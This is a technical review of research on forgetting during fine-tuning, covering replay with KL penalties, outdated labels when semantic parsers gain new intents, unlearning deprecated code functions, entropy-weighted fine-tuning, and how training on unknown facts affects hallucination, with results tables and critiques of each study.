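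The KL penalty almost completely prevented forgetting, whether it was applied to the model's own text or to OLMo 3's pretraining data. Next-token loss on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning did. That text did not come from the Llama model, so next-token loss trained the model to imitate another dataset, whereas the KL penalty trained it to keep its old predictions. The researchers measured learning by how well the model predicted the next token of held-out Verilog, which doesn't show whether the circuits it writes would work.

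Replay also allows faster training. In tests with much smaller models that moved from English to Spanish, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps with no further benefit. With replay, the models could train at a high rate without forgetting much, so they reached the same Spanish loss sooner.

### Models with no room left

Replay can't preserve everything if the model has no spare capacity. The two-weight model can fit the old and new examples together, but a third example will usually conflict with one of them. Language models have far more capacity, which Marek and colleagues estimate at roughly two to four bits per weight. At that rate, their model with six million weights could store 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

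One copy of the model was pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and another on about 17,000, and both were then fine-tuned on Spanish with replay. The first learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. With weak replay, heavily trained models reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With strong replay, they forgot less English but never reached the target.

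Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that started from the same pretraining loss, although replay had a larger effect than size. Developers now often train small models for a long time to make them cheaper to run. Marek and colleagues cite ratios of up to 60,000 training tokens per weight, so some released models may have little spare capacity. But most of their experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, and they inferred spare capacity from size and training length instead of measuring it.

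### The choice of text to replay

Text that a chatbot generates without a prompt may not cover the tasks people use it for. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models, each with about three or four billion weights, on facts from technical documents or recent biomedical papers. One model's accuracy on the biomedical questions rose by 21 percentage points, but its score for following instructions fell from 71% to 9%.

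The models had picked up the style of their training data, in which answers averaged about 30 tokens, and their typical response to an instruction shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the options instead of asking for a written answer. Much of the damage was therefore to how the models responded, as in the cases of spurious forgetting described earlier.

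To prevent this, Shi and colleagues had each old model answer 9,600 general instructions once. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty kept the new model close to the old one on those answers. The table compares this method with other choices of text and loss, with results averaged over three models and two sets of facts. Forgetting is the average drop in score on five general benchmarks, with any gain counted as zero.

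| Replayed text | Replay loss | Gain on new facts | Forgetting | Change in instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.2 points | 28.1 points | −44.9 points |
| Answers from the new training data | KL | 14.0 | 20.6 | −43.3 |
| Unprompted text from the old model | KL | 15.6 | 9.2 | −14.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | Next-token | 15.7 | 7.5 | −7.4 |
| The old model's answers to the same instructions | Next-token | 15.0 | 3.1 | −4.0 |
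| The old model's answers to the same instructions | KL | 15.5 | 2.4 | −2.6 |

Changing the text made much more difference than changing the loss. The old model's own answers also prevented forgetting better than the dataset's answers, which fits the results of Huang and colleagues.

The comparison is less fair to unprompted text because Shi and colleagues tuned the replay strength for their own method, settling on λ = 0.25, whereas Marek and colleagues had used 10 in their mathematics experiment. The replayed instructions also covered mathematics, code and instruction following, which three of the benchmarks tested. LoRA, trained at ten times the learning rate of the other methods, learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning here. It gained 5.1 points on the new facts and forgot 13.7.

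For Jupiter-N, the model trained for Welsh and British culture, Drayson took the replay examples from three sources:

- 15,000 examples from the original model's published training data
- 8,200 responses that the original model wrote to chat and instruction prompts
- 2,060 of its longer reasoning traces

Together these made up about 22% of the examples but only a tenth of the tokens, because the new examples of work in a computer terminal were very long. Training used next-token loss and LoRA. The model improved at following instructions and kept its score in mathematics. But Drayson did not train a 120-billion-parameter version without replay, so we can't tell from these results how much replay contributed.

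Earlier trials with a four-billion-parameter model did include such a comparison.

| Model | Instruction following | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned without generated replay | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| Fine-tuned with generated replay | 88.2% | 81.1% |

The model generated the examples from chat and instruction prompts. Replaying them restored most of the lost ability to follow instructions but none of the lost mathematical ability. Drayson changed other training settings between the runs, so this result is only suggestive.

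### Missing abilities and repeated mistakes

Rare abilities are hard to protect with random samples. If a model uses an ability in one of every 100,000 texts it writes, a set of 10,000 texts has only about a 10% chance of including it. A developer can add prompts for important abilities, but only for the ones they think of. Shi and colleagues did not test whether their replayed instructions also preserved safety behaviour or the handling of long documents. A developer worried about refusals could include dangerous requests among the prompts, if the old model still refused them.

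Replay also requires extra training. Shi and colleagues used as many replayed sequences as new ones, and the replayed answers contained about ten times as many tokens. Each model trained on biomedical facts still took no more than 2.22 hours on one graphics processor, which is modest for models of this size. Marek and colleagues usually made the replay batch a quarter the size of the new one. The KL penalty also requires running the old model on the replayed text or storing its probabilities.

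Generated examples also carry over the old model's mistakes, as distillation does. If developers have changed the correct commands since a parser was trained, the examples it generates will contain outdated commands. A model that has memorised personal details might also reproduce them, so deleting the original data does not guarantee privacy.

None of these studies measured churn by counting all the answers that changed. Bai and colleagues used mix-cd to look for negative flips, but judged it by average accuracy and loss. Shi and colleagues looked at the questions that the old models had answered correctly and found that the new ones failed least often, on less than 20% of them, when a response stayed within a quarter of its old length. This is a negative flip rate, but it combines all the fine-tuning methods and leaves out positive flips. A KL penalty on replayed text should reduce churn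 on similar inputs, though these studies didn't test this.

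## Old training data that contradicts the new labels

Suppose a voice assistant has treated "Play the latest episode of my history podcast" as a request for generic media, and its developers add a separate intent for podcasts. They write a few dozen new examples, but the old training set still contains podcast requests with the generic label, which is now wrong. *Overcoming Conflicting Data when Updating a Neural Semantic Parser* (Gaddy, Kouzemtchenko and colleagues, 2020) studies the harm that such conflicting data does and ways to limit it.

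Distance penalties, distillation and replay are all meant to preserve the old answers, but here the old answers are wrong. Suppose the correct output for the old input in the two-weight example changes from 1 to 2. Elastic weight consolidation, distillation on the old input and replay with its old label all pull the output back towards 1, while plain fine-tuning happens to reach 2.

A developer can't count on such luck. The parser has to change how it labels podcast requests but not song requests, even though both have the same label in the old data.

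### Changed and unchanged requests

Gaddy and colleagues sorted the examples for an update into three groups. One of their updates split a new intent for traffic off from an older one for road conditions:

- Changed examples need a new label. "Where is there construction on the highway?" moves from road conditions to traffic.
- Unchanged examples keep their label, but only someone who reads the request can tell. "Are roads icy?" is still about road conditions.
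- Trivially unchanged examples keep their label, and the old label is enough to show it. The update can't affect a request for directions, because it applies only to requests labelled as road conditions.

The researchers simulated five updates by working backwards from TOP, a public dataset of over 40,000 English requests about navigation and events. They treated its labels as the correct ones after each update. For the traffic update, they set aside some traffic requests as new examples and relabelled the rest as road conditions, as if the traffic intent did not yet exist.

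Another update introduced an intent for requests about arrival times, which the old labels marked as unsupported. A third added a slot for obstructions, as in "Which route to work has less traffic?" Of the last two updates, one created an intent from a related one and changed its slots, and the other created an intent from requests that had been spread over several old ones.

### The cost of a few outdated labels

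In the first experiment, the old data contained 50 outdated examples, and the new data contained between 25 and 200 examples with the correct labels. The table compares the parser's exact-match accuracy on changed requests with and without the outdated examples, averaged over the five updates.

| New examples | With 50 outdated examples | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.0% | 47.2% |
| 50 | 35.6% | 57.6% |
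| 100 | 45.4% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 58.6% | 69.8% |

The cross-entropy loss partly explains this. If a model can't distinguish two groups of requests, it minimises the loss by giving each label a probability equal to its share of the examples. With 50 outdated examples and 25 new ones, the new label gets a probability of one third, so the model predicts the old label.

With 200 new examples, the new label's share is 80%, so the model should always predict it, but the outdated examples still lowered the score by 11 points. Perhaps some test requests resembled an outdated example more closely than any new one. The drop also varied between updates. With 200 new examples, it was zero for the obstruction slot and 20 points for the intent drawn from several old intents.

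### Fine-tuning, separate heads and filtering

The main experiment was harder because developers supplied only 50 changed and 50 unchanged examples, while the old data contained 135 to 9,894 outdated ones, depending on the update. Gaddy and colleagues tried three ways to use the old data without learning its outdated labels.

Two-stage fine-tuning first trains the parser on all the old data. It then continues training on the 100 new examples and the old examples whose labels are trivially unchanged, so the second stage contains no outdated labels.

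The multi-task method gives one network two output layers, or heads. The old head trains on the old data, and the new head trains on the new examples and the trivially unchanged ones. Both heads share the layers below, so the new head can benefit indirectly from all the old data. After training, developers discard the old head.

The filtering method trains a classifier on the 100 new examples to distinguish changed requests from unchanged ones, then runs it on the old data. The parser trains on the old examples classified as unchanged. Developers can drop the others or use them to teach only the intent, since they usually know the correct intent for a changed request even if they don't know the correct slots. The parser writes the intent first, so training can apply the loss only to that token.

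The table gives accuracy on each group, averaged over the five updates and five training runs. The overall score weights the three groups equally.

| Training | Changed | Unchanged | Trivially unchanged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data only | 0.0% | 71.7% | 76.0% | 49.2% |
| New data only | 53.8% | 24.0% | 77.6% | 51.8% |
| Old and new data mixed | 3.1% | 71.2% | 75.4% | 49.9% |
| Two-stage fine-tuning | 62.1% | 39.6% | 78.0% | 59.9% |
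| Separate heads | 65.5% | 65.5% | 78.0% | 69.7% |
| Filter, dropping changed examples | 51.4% | 69.3% | 76.3% | 65.6% |
| Filter, with intent loss | 68.3% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 71.5% |
| All old data relabelled | 78.4% | 70.0% | 75.6% | 74.7% |

The parser barely learned the change when trained on a mix of old and new data. It got 13% of changed requests right in the update with 135 outdated examples, and none in the two updates with more than 3,000. Repeating the new examples to balance them against the outdated ones made almost no difference.

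The filter with intent loss closed 86% of the gap between the best baseline (51.8%) and full relabelling, which would require thousands of new annotations for many updates. Filtering alone helped much less with changed requests, probably because even a good classifier misses some outdated examples. The classifier's accuracy was above 90% for many updates, but in the traffic update, missing a tenth of the 9,894 outdated examples would leave about 990 wrong labels and 50 right ones. The intent loss adds thousands of examples with the right intent, and it raised accuracy on changed requests in that update from 55.2% to 83.4%.

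The separate heads did slightly better than this on changed requests in two updates. But in the update that added the obstruction slot, they scored 39.0%, compared with 59.2% for the filter with intent loss.

Two-stage fine-tuning learned most of the change but forgot much of what should have stayed the same. Its accuracy on unchanged requests was 39.6%, compared with 71.7% for the old model. The equal weighting obscures how much this could matter to users. For the obstruction slot, changed requests make up less than 2% of the data, and unchanged requests make up 59%. If users' requests came in those proportions, fine-tuning would lower the parser's accuracy from about 75% to 55%, while the filter with intent loss would raise it to 78%.

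Gaddy and colleagues did not measure churn. Since churn is at least as large as the fall in accuracy, fine-tuning must have changed at least 32% of the answers to unchanged requests. With the filter, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, but many more answers could have changed if corrections offset some of the new errors.

The simulated labels are also more consistent than real ones, because a rule assigned all the outdated labels in each update, whereas real annotators may have labeled podcasts in several ways. Each experiment made only one update, so errors could not build up. A team using these methods still needs the old data and a rule for finding trivially unchanged examples. The filter also requires the changed examples in the new data to be marked, though running the old parser on that data could identify them. The intent loss works for only one new intent at a time, because with several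 the classifier would also have to choose between them.

### Label noise and concept drift

Outdated labels are wrong labels, but Gaddy and colleagues point out that they are distributed very differently from most label noise. In the arrival-time update, 1,569 outdated examples made up about 4% of the training data. If those errors were scattered at random, about 96% of the examples similar to any request would still have the right label. But they all concerned arrival times, where they outnumbered the new examples by 31 to 1. A method for noisy data that discards labels when they disagree with similar examples would throw out the new labels.

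Intended changes also overlap with concept drift, which *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y). *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) reserves "drift" for changes in p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input. Moving podcasts to a new intent is drift by that definition, but Gaddy and colleagues use the term for unintended changes, which are often gradual. Developers who change labels on purpose know when the change takes effect and can describe it, so they don't have to infer it from a rise in errors.

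Errors can also rise for reasons that don't call for new labels. If a fault in the speech recogniser turns "podcast" into "broadcast", the parser will make more mistakes on podcast requests, much as it would after a change of labels. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* notes that a detector based on error rates may not distinguish corrupted data from real drift, and that adapting to the corruption would be a mistake.

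### Relabelling part of the old data

If an exact rule determines the labels, developers can work out which examples a revision affects. Lowering the threshold for a suspicious payment from 5,000 to 3,000 affects only payments between those amounts. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) extends this to rules with several conditions. Suppose a payment is suspicious only if it is both foreign and large. If a revision changes the meaning of "large", every domestic payment keeps its label.

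Lamaakal's method keeps a label only if the rule logically guarantees it, and checks the remaining examples against the new rule. It then fine-tunes the old model on the relabelled examples while rehearsing a sample of the stable ones. The table shows averages over four datasets, covering payments, census data, network traffic and research papers.

| Method | Accuracy | Old data rechecked | Time |
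|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no update | 82.7% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary replay | 89.2% | 17.5% | 325 s |
| Lamaakal's method | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |

In theory the method finds every affected record, but in these tests it found only 94.6% of them. It also saves little when a revision affects most of the data, and people must still label the doubtful cases when a rule requires human judgement.

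Sometimes an old label is imprecise rather than wrong. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) studied classifiers whose categories become finer, as when "dog" splits into breeds. It used one set of wildlife photographs labelled with 123 broad groups and another labelled with 810 species. Fine-tuning the old model on the species labels alone gave 73.6% accuracy. Adding the old photographs with their broad labels raised this to 83.0%. Using the broad labels to correct the model's species predictions raised it to 84.3%, nearly the 84.5% reached when every photograph had a species label.

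Lin and colleagues therefore recommend spending a fixed labelling budget on new examples instead of relabelling old ones. A "generic media" label could help in the same way because it rules out a weather request, but an "unsupported" label could not help if the assistant now supports the request. Using the old labels as broad categories gave no improvement over simply training on both sets when a new version of a street-scene dataset merged some categories and split others. *CLEO* (2024) also reports that existing methods for adding new classes have shortcomings when old classes are refined.

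### Policies that change

Content moderation has the same problem on a larger scale. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabelling old data after guidelines change is often impractical. In *CaseLaw* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues built a test from 50,000 social network posts, 10,000 of which needed different labels after a policy revision. A fine-tuned model's average precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% after the revision, and its recall from 76.6% to 65.6%. A model would also get worse without any retraining, so these figures don't isolate the harm from training on outdated labels. Lu and colleagues' system avoids retraining by looking up labelled cases.

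*ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models that can also process images to correct old labels on advertisements. One model generates arguments that an advertisement breaks the new policy, another generates arguments that it doesn't, and a third classifies the advertisement using the policy's text. In one case, the third model classified an advertisement promising six years of elementary mathematics in 15 days as a violation of a new rule on tutoring. These classifications then guide further training by reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues report that their method, using few newly labelled examples, gives better results than ordinary fine-tuning, but the third model's mistakes can add new errors to the training data.

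Testing an updated model may not reveal outdated labels left in its training data. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026) compared two low-rank adapters for a language model, one trained on decisions under an old policy and the other on decisions under its replacement. The two training sets contradicted each other on 32 cases, yet the adapters gave identical answers to all 80 test inputs when the prompt left out the policy. The outdated examples may have done little harm on those inputs, but the result shows that passing such a test can't prove the training data is current.

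Salas therefore recommends checking every old example that a team keeps, even those that appear unaffected in its records. In a simulation of six policy changes, complete records of which examples depended on which rules identified all 40 outdated labels. Deleting one link from the records for each change left six of the 40 undetected.

### Outdated code in language models

Pretraining data can teach a language model outdated answers, even though the data has no intent labels to correct. Software libraries replace old functions with new ones, but the training data still contains code that calls the old ones. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods for making code models stop using 145 such functions. These methods are meant to cause forgetting, but only of the outdated calls.

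The tests covered three models with between one and three billion weights, and included only cases where the original model produced the outdated call. Gradient difference, which raises the loss on outdated calls while lowering it on examples to be kept, gave the best trade-off. More aggressive methods removed the outdated calls but also damaged other code.

Liu and colleagues chose not to train towards a fixed replacement because a program can often be written in several ways. For one position check, one of a model's five completions used the outdated function, one used its official replacement and three used other functions. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) instead trains the model towards the official replacement and reports that this also increases correct replacements.

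Functions that became outdated after a model's training data ended were much harder to remove. That data contains many examples of the old function and few, if any, warnings against it, much like the updates in which outdated examples greatly outnumbered new ones.

Replaying old text can also worsen a model's predictions in fields that change quickly. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 114 successive collections of web pages. Replaying earlier pages improved predictions of mathematics answers and of the documentation for NumPy, a long-established Python library, but worsened predictions of programming answers on Stack Overflow and of the documentation for PyTorch, a newer library. The researchers attribute the PyTorch result to giving too much weight to pages from before PyTorch's release. Those pages may therefore have lacked the relevant information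 rather than contradicted it.

Even if a team removes every outdated example, a model that has already learned the old answer still has it in its weights. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) found that training older GPT models on facts that contradicted stored ones severely damaged unrelated knowledge, whereas adding entirely new facts mostly did not.

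## New training data that contradicts what the model has learned

The outdated podcast labels were in the old training set, so a team could find them by comparing old examples with new ones. A new example can also contradict what the model has learned. Suppose a team has no old data, only a new example labelled "play podcast" and a parser that gives "generic media" a probability of 0.97 for the same request. The team can then detect the conflict only from the parser's probabilities. Gaddy and colleagues chose which old examples to drop, whereas the methods below mostly adjust how strongly the model trains on each new one.

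### Confident conflicts

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, use two numbers to find such disagreements in the training text of a language model. One is p, the probability that the model gives to the next token in the text. The other is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely it spreads its probability:

H = −Σ P(v) ln P(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

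When the model gives a token a low probability p, it may be unsure what comes next or nearly certain of a different token. Entropy is high in the first case and low in the second. Diao and colleagues call a token with low probability and low entropy a "confident conflict". In their illustration, the model expects "ball" but the training text has "truncated icosahedron". The probabilities below are invented.

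| Model's prediction | Token in the text | p | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ball" 0.97, "sphere" 0.02, "truncated" 0.01 | "truncated" | 0.01 | 0.15 | 4.61 |
| Eleven other words at 0.09 each, "truncated" 0.01 | "truncated" | 0.01 | 2.43 | 4.61 |
| "ball" 0.97, "sphere" 0.02, "truncated" 0.01 | "ball" | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Only the top row is a confident conflict. The top two rows have the same cross-entropy loss because the loss depends only on p.

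A model's own text contains few of these tokens, far fewer than text from people or other models. For example, a model with the top row's probabilities would write "truncated" only once in a hundred tries. This may partly explain why training on a model's own answers caused less forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In the data that Diao and colleagues examined, confident conflicts were often specific names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms or noise.

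In a pilot experiment, they fine-tuned a model on mathematics but excluded from the loss every token in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated the loss of general abilities, and they conclude that confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. But masking also reduces the amount of training, so a comparison run that masked the same number of other tokens would strengthen the evidence.

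They attribute the damage to large gradients. For the confident conflict, the gradient with respect to the output scores (again the probabilities minus the target) is 0.97 for "ball", 0.02 for "sphere" and −0.99 for "truncated". For the unsure prediction, it is −0.99 for "truncated" and 0.09 for each of the other eleven words. The gradients' lengths are 1.39 and 1.03, so a single step at the output is only about a third larger in the confident case. The total change required differs more, because to become the most probable token, "truncated" has to gain 4.6 on its rival's score in the confident case (the logarithm of 0.97/0.01) and 2.2 in the unsure one.

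### Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning

Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) keeps every token but multiplies its loss by the entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

loss = −Σ (H_t / ln 20) ln p_t

The sum runs over the tokens t in the training text. EAFT calculates H_t from the 20 most probable tokens, whose entropy can't exceed ln 20, or about 3.0. This takes almost no extra memory, and the result has a correlation of 0.999 with the entropy over the full vocabulary.

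For the confident conflict, the weight is 0.15/3.0, or 0.05, which reduces the loss from 4.61 to 0.24. If training treats the weight as a constant, the gradient for "truncated" shrinks from −0.99 to −0.05. The unsure prediction has a weight of 0.81 and keeps most of its loss, so it has about 16 times as much influence as the conflict. The weight doesn't depend on the label, so the correctly predicted "ball" also gets 0.05. This has little effect because its loss was already only 0.03.

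Methods that use only p can't distinguish a conflict from an unsure prediction. One of them, DFT, weights each token by p itself, according to *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026), so both cases get a weight of 0.01. The token reweighting that Lin, Wang and colleagues proposed also reduces the weight of improbable tokens. These formulas shrink the gradients from conflicts, although Diao and colleagues say that such methods risk amplifying them. The problem is that the formulas also shrink the gradients from unfamiliar material. With DFT, Qwen3-4B's average score in mathematics fell from 68.3% to 63.5%.

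*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) combines the two numbers into an "entropy advantage", ln p + H, which is the label's log-probability minus the average log-probability of tokens drawn from the model. It is −4.5 for the confident conflict, −2.2 for the unsure prediction and 0.1 for the correct one.

The table compares EAFT with standard fine-tuning. Each general score averages the results of an instruction-following test, a test of working out what pronouns refer to in Chinese, and MMLU.

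| Model and new domain | New domain: before | New domain: standard | New domain: EAFT | General change: standard | General change: EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 68.3% | 69.4% | 69.3% | −4.3 points | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 43.8% | 66.5% | 65.5% | −3.2 points | −1.1 points |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5% | 40.1% | 39.4% | −6.0 points | −3.9 points |
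| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6% | 73.6% | 73.7% | −4.8 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, tool use | 60.5% | 61.4% | 60.8% | −6.3 points | −3.6 points |

(The paper gives the first general loss as 4.6 points, but its scores on the three tests average to 4.3.)

EAFT reduced forgetting in every row. The best evidence that it can do so without greatly reducing learning comes from the 32-billion-parameter model, which had a lot to learn and gained 21.7 points with EAFT, compared with 22.7 without it. The smaller Qwen models gained about a point at most, so they provide little evidence about learning. On tool use, EAFT achieved only a third of the small gain from standard fine-tuning.

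Results varied more across individual tests than across the averages. Most of Qwen3-4B's forgetting in mathematics training was on the Chinese pronoun test. Its score there fell from 85.2% to 74.5% with standard fine-tuning and to 83.7% with EAFT. GLM4-9B lost 12.9 points on MMLU with standard fine-tuning and still lost 9.4 with EAFT. All the methods used the same learning rate and ten passes through the data, so a lower rate might have prevented some of the forgetting.

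Diao and colleagues also tried discarding the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy. This prevented forgetting but lowered the mathematics score to 65.6%, below the model's starting score. They infer that confident conflicts contain something the model needs to learn. But this mask, unlike the one in the pilot, also removed tokens that the model already predicted correctly, so we can't tell from this result which of the discarded tokens mattered.

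### Facts the model does not know

A new fact can be unfamiliar without contradicting a confident prediction. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether training on such facts makes a model get other facts wrong. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions and answers. For each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, then sorted the facts into four grades:

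- Highly known: the most probable answer was right with every prompt (24% of facts).
- Maybe known: it was right with some prompts (23%).
- Weakly known: it was never right, but some of the samples were (17%).
- Unknown: no answer was right (36%).

For instance, when asked where Benedict is, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas, but never Hubbard County. Such varied answers suggest high entropy, in which case EAFT would train on the fact at nearly full strength.

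The researchers fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of facts from each grade and tested it on other facts. They stopped training either when accuracy on separate validation questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes, or after 50 passes, when the model had learned the whole training set.

| Facts in the training set | All test facts: early stop | All test facts: 50 passes | Highly known test facts: early stop | Highly known test facts: 50 passes |
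|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model lost over 40% of the facts it had previously answered most reliably. The harm came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training on a mix of the two was stopped early, the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Leaving the unknown facts out of the training set made almost no difference with early stopping, but it helped a great deal when training ran for 50 passes. The harm also spread to kinds of questions that were not in the training set.

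Relabelling the unknown examples "I don't know" also helped, but the model gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones. When half the training facts were known and half unknown, and training stopped early, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% wrongly, compared with 43% and 57% without the relabelling.

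Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat the new errors as forgetting instead. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% and fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the model was trained without the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

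Their remedy was a form of self-distillation close to Learning without Forgetting. They trained the model on the known facts for one pass to teach it the answer format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained on all the facts with a KL penalty towards that teacher. Accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. The penalty used the same batches as the rest of the training, and half of the examples in them were known facts of the same kinds as the test facts. This may be why the penalty worked better than it had when a model trained on photographs was fine-tuned on handwritten digits. Elastic weight consolidation, LoRA and other methods that limit changes to the weights left accuracy at 78% to 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

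If a team doesn't need the new facts, it can keep the model from learning them by training only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. When researchers tried this, the model learned the answer format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the old facts stayed at 93%. In the larger models they tested, they had to train only one part of the attention layers to get this protection.

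To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In two more sets, they replaced one or two tokens of each invented name with random ones. Similarity below is the average cosine similarity, measured before fine-tuning, between the model's internal states for the invented places and for real cities. A value of 1 means the states point in the same direction.

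| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Names built from real ones | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

After learning a million new facts, the model lost 39 points when the new places had name-like names and at most 4 when they had random identifiers, so a simple lack of storage can't explain the loss. The proposed explanation, which resembles Palit and colleagues' model of overlapping keys, is that the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan there.

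The researchers find this hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply learns to guess, since it learned equally unsupported facts in every case. But the result may not rule out guessing. A model could learn to guess about things with name-like names but not about random identifiers, and that habit would also grow with similarity.

### Contradictions inside the new dataset

New examples can also contradict each other. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for examples that models still got wrong after fine-tuning on them. They turned each training example into a multiple-choice question and asked the model that question repeatedly. On average, 15.3% of the examples in ten datasets remained unlearned. The researchers attributed 14.1% of these failures to contradictions within the data and 13.2% to conflicts with what the original model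 had learned.

Their method for contradictions within the data has three steps:

1. Compare the examples by meaning, using a separate language model, and flag pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
2. Ask GPT-4 or a similar model whether each example in the pair is correct, and remove any that it judges wrong.
3. If both are correct, put them in separate training batches, and review the grouping at intervals.

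Two contradictory examples can both be correct if each leaves out some context. One answer might give 16 as the age at which children's data loses special protection and another might give 14, because the first refers to European law and the second to Chinese law.

On a mixture of question-answering datasets, removing wrong examples raised Qwen-7B's accuracy from 82.3% to 83.8%. Separating pairs raised it to 84.5%, and doing both raised it to 85.1%. Three other models improved by similar amounts.

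It isn't obvious why separation should help. No weights let the two-weight model output both 1 and 3 for the same input. Training on both examples in one batch pulls the output towards 2, while separate batches pull it towards 1 and 3 in turn. Separation can help only if the inputs differ enough for the model to learn to tell them apart, and even then the total pull from the data is the same. The method also flags similar pairs whether or not they disagree, so some of the gain may come from spreading near-duplicates across batches, which makes each batch more varied.

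### Corrections that look like errors

Suppose the parser gives "generic media" 0.97, "play music" 0.02 and "play podcast" 0.01, and the new label is "play podcast". These probabilities match those in the "truncated" example, so EAFT gives the example a weight of 0.05. The low weight protects the parser if the label is an annotator's mistake, but obstructs the update if the developers have just created the podcast intent. No formula that uses only p and H can treat the two cases differently, because p and H are the same in both.

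EAFT slows a correction but doesn't block it completely. If training brings the parser to a probability of 0.5 for each of two intents, the weight rises to 0.23 and the update speeds up. But in Diao and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the loss on low-entropy conflicts stayed roughly level throughout training, which suggests that the model never became that uncertain about most of them. They acknowledge that EAFT would hinder the correction of outdated facts and preserve confident errors, though they did not test either case.

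Xue and colleagues use almost the same signal for the opposite purpose. They flag an example when the original model gives a high probability to an answer that differs from the label, but assume the label is right. Before fine-tuning, they continue pretraining on text about the subject mixed with four times as much general text. This raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points on four sets of questions. When they applied continued pretraining to OLMo 2 7B, it gave the new answers more often in their case studies, but its MMLU score fell by 3.5% and its score on a multilingual version by 8.1%. That training also added missing facts, so the corrections may not have caused the whole decline. Still, their method may reduce general ability, while that of Diao and colleagues may leave old errors in place.

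Detecting a conflict is easier than resolving it. Clemente and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity and gradients to label facts as new, familiar or contradictory. It was 95% accurate with a pretrained GPT-2 model. The contradictory facts in their data were deliberately false, so the classifier learned to recognise disagreement but could not learn which side was right.

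That information has to come from outside the model's probabilities. Developers who change a label on purpose can mark the affected examples, as Gaddy and colleagues' filter requires. For facts, a date or a source can help. In one of Xue and colleagues' cases, the original model named Donald Trump as the current US president, while the 2023 training label was Joe Biden. The label corrected the model at the time, but it has been wrong since January 2025. A second model can check the evidence, though one trained before a change might reject the correct new label.

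When a model confidently disagrees with a training answer, the two sometimes differ only in wording. For example, "ball" and "truncated icosahedron" can both be right. Having the original model rewrite the training answers in its own words, as Huang and colleagues did for replay, might remove many of these differences and leave the conflicts over facts.

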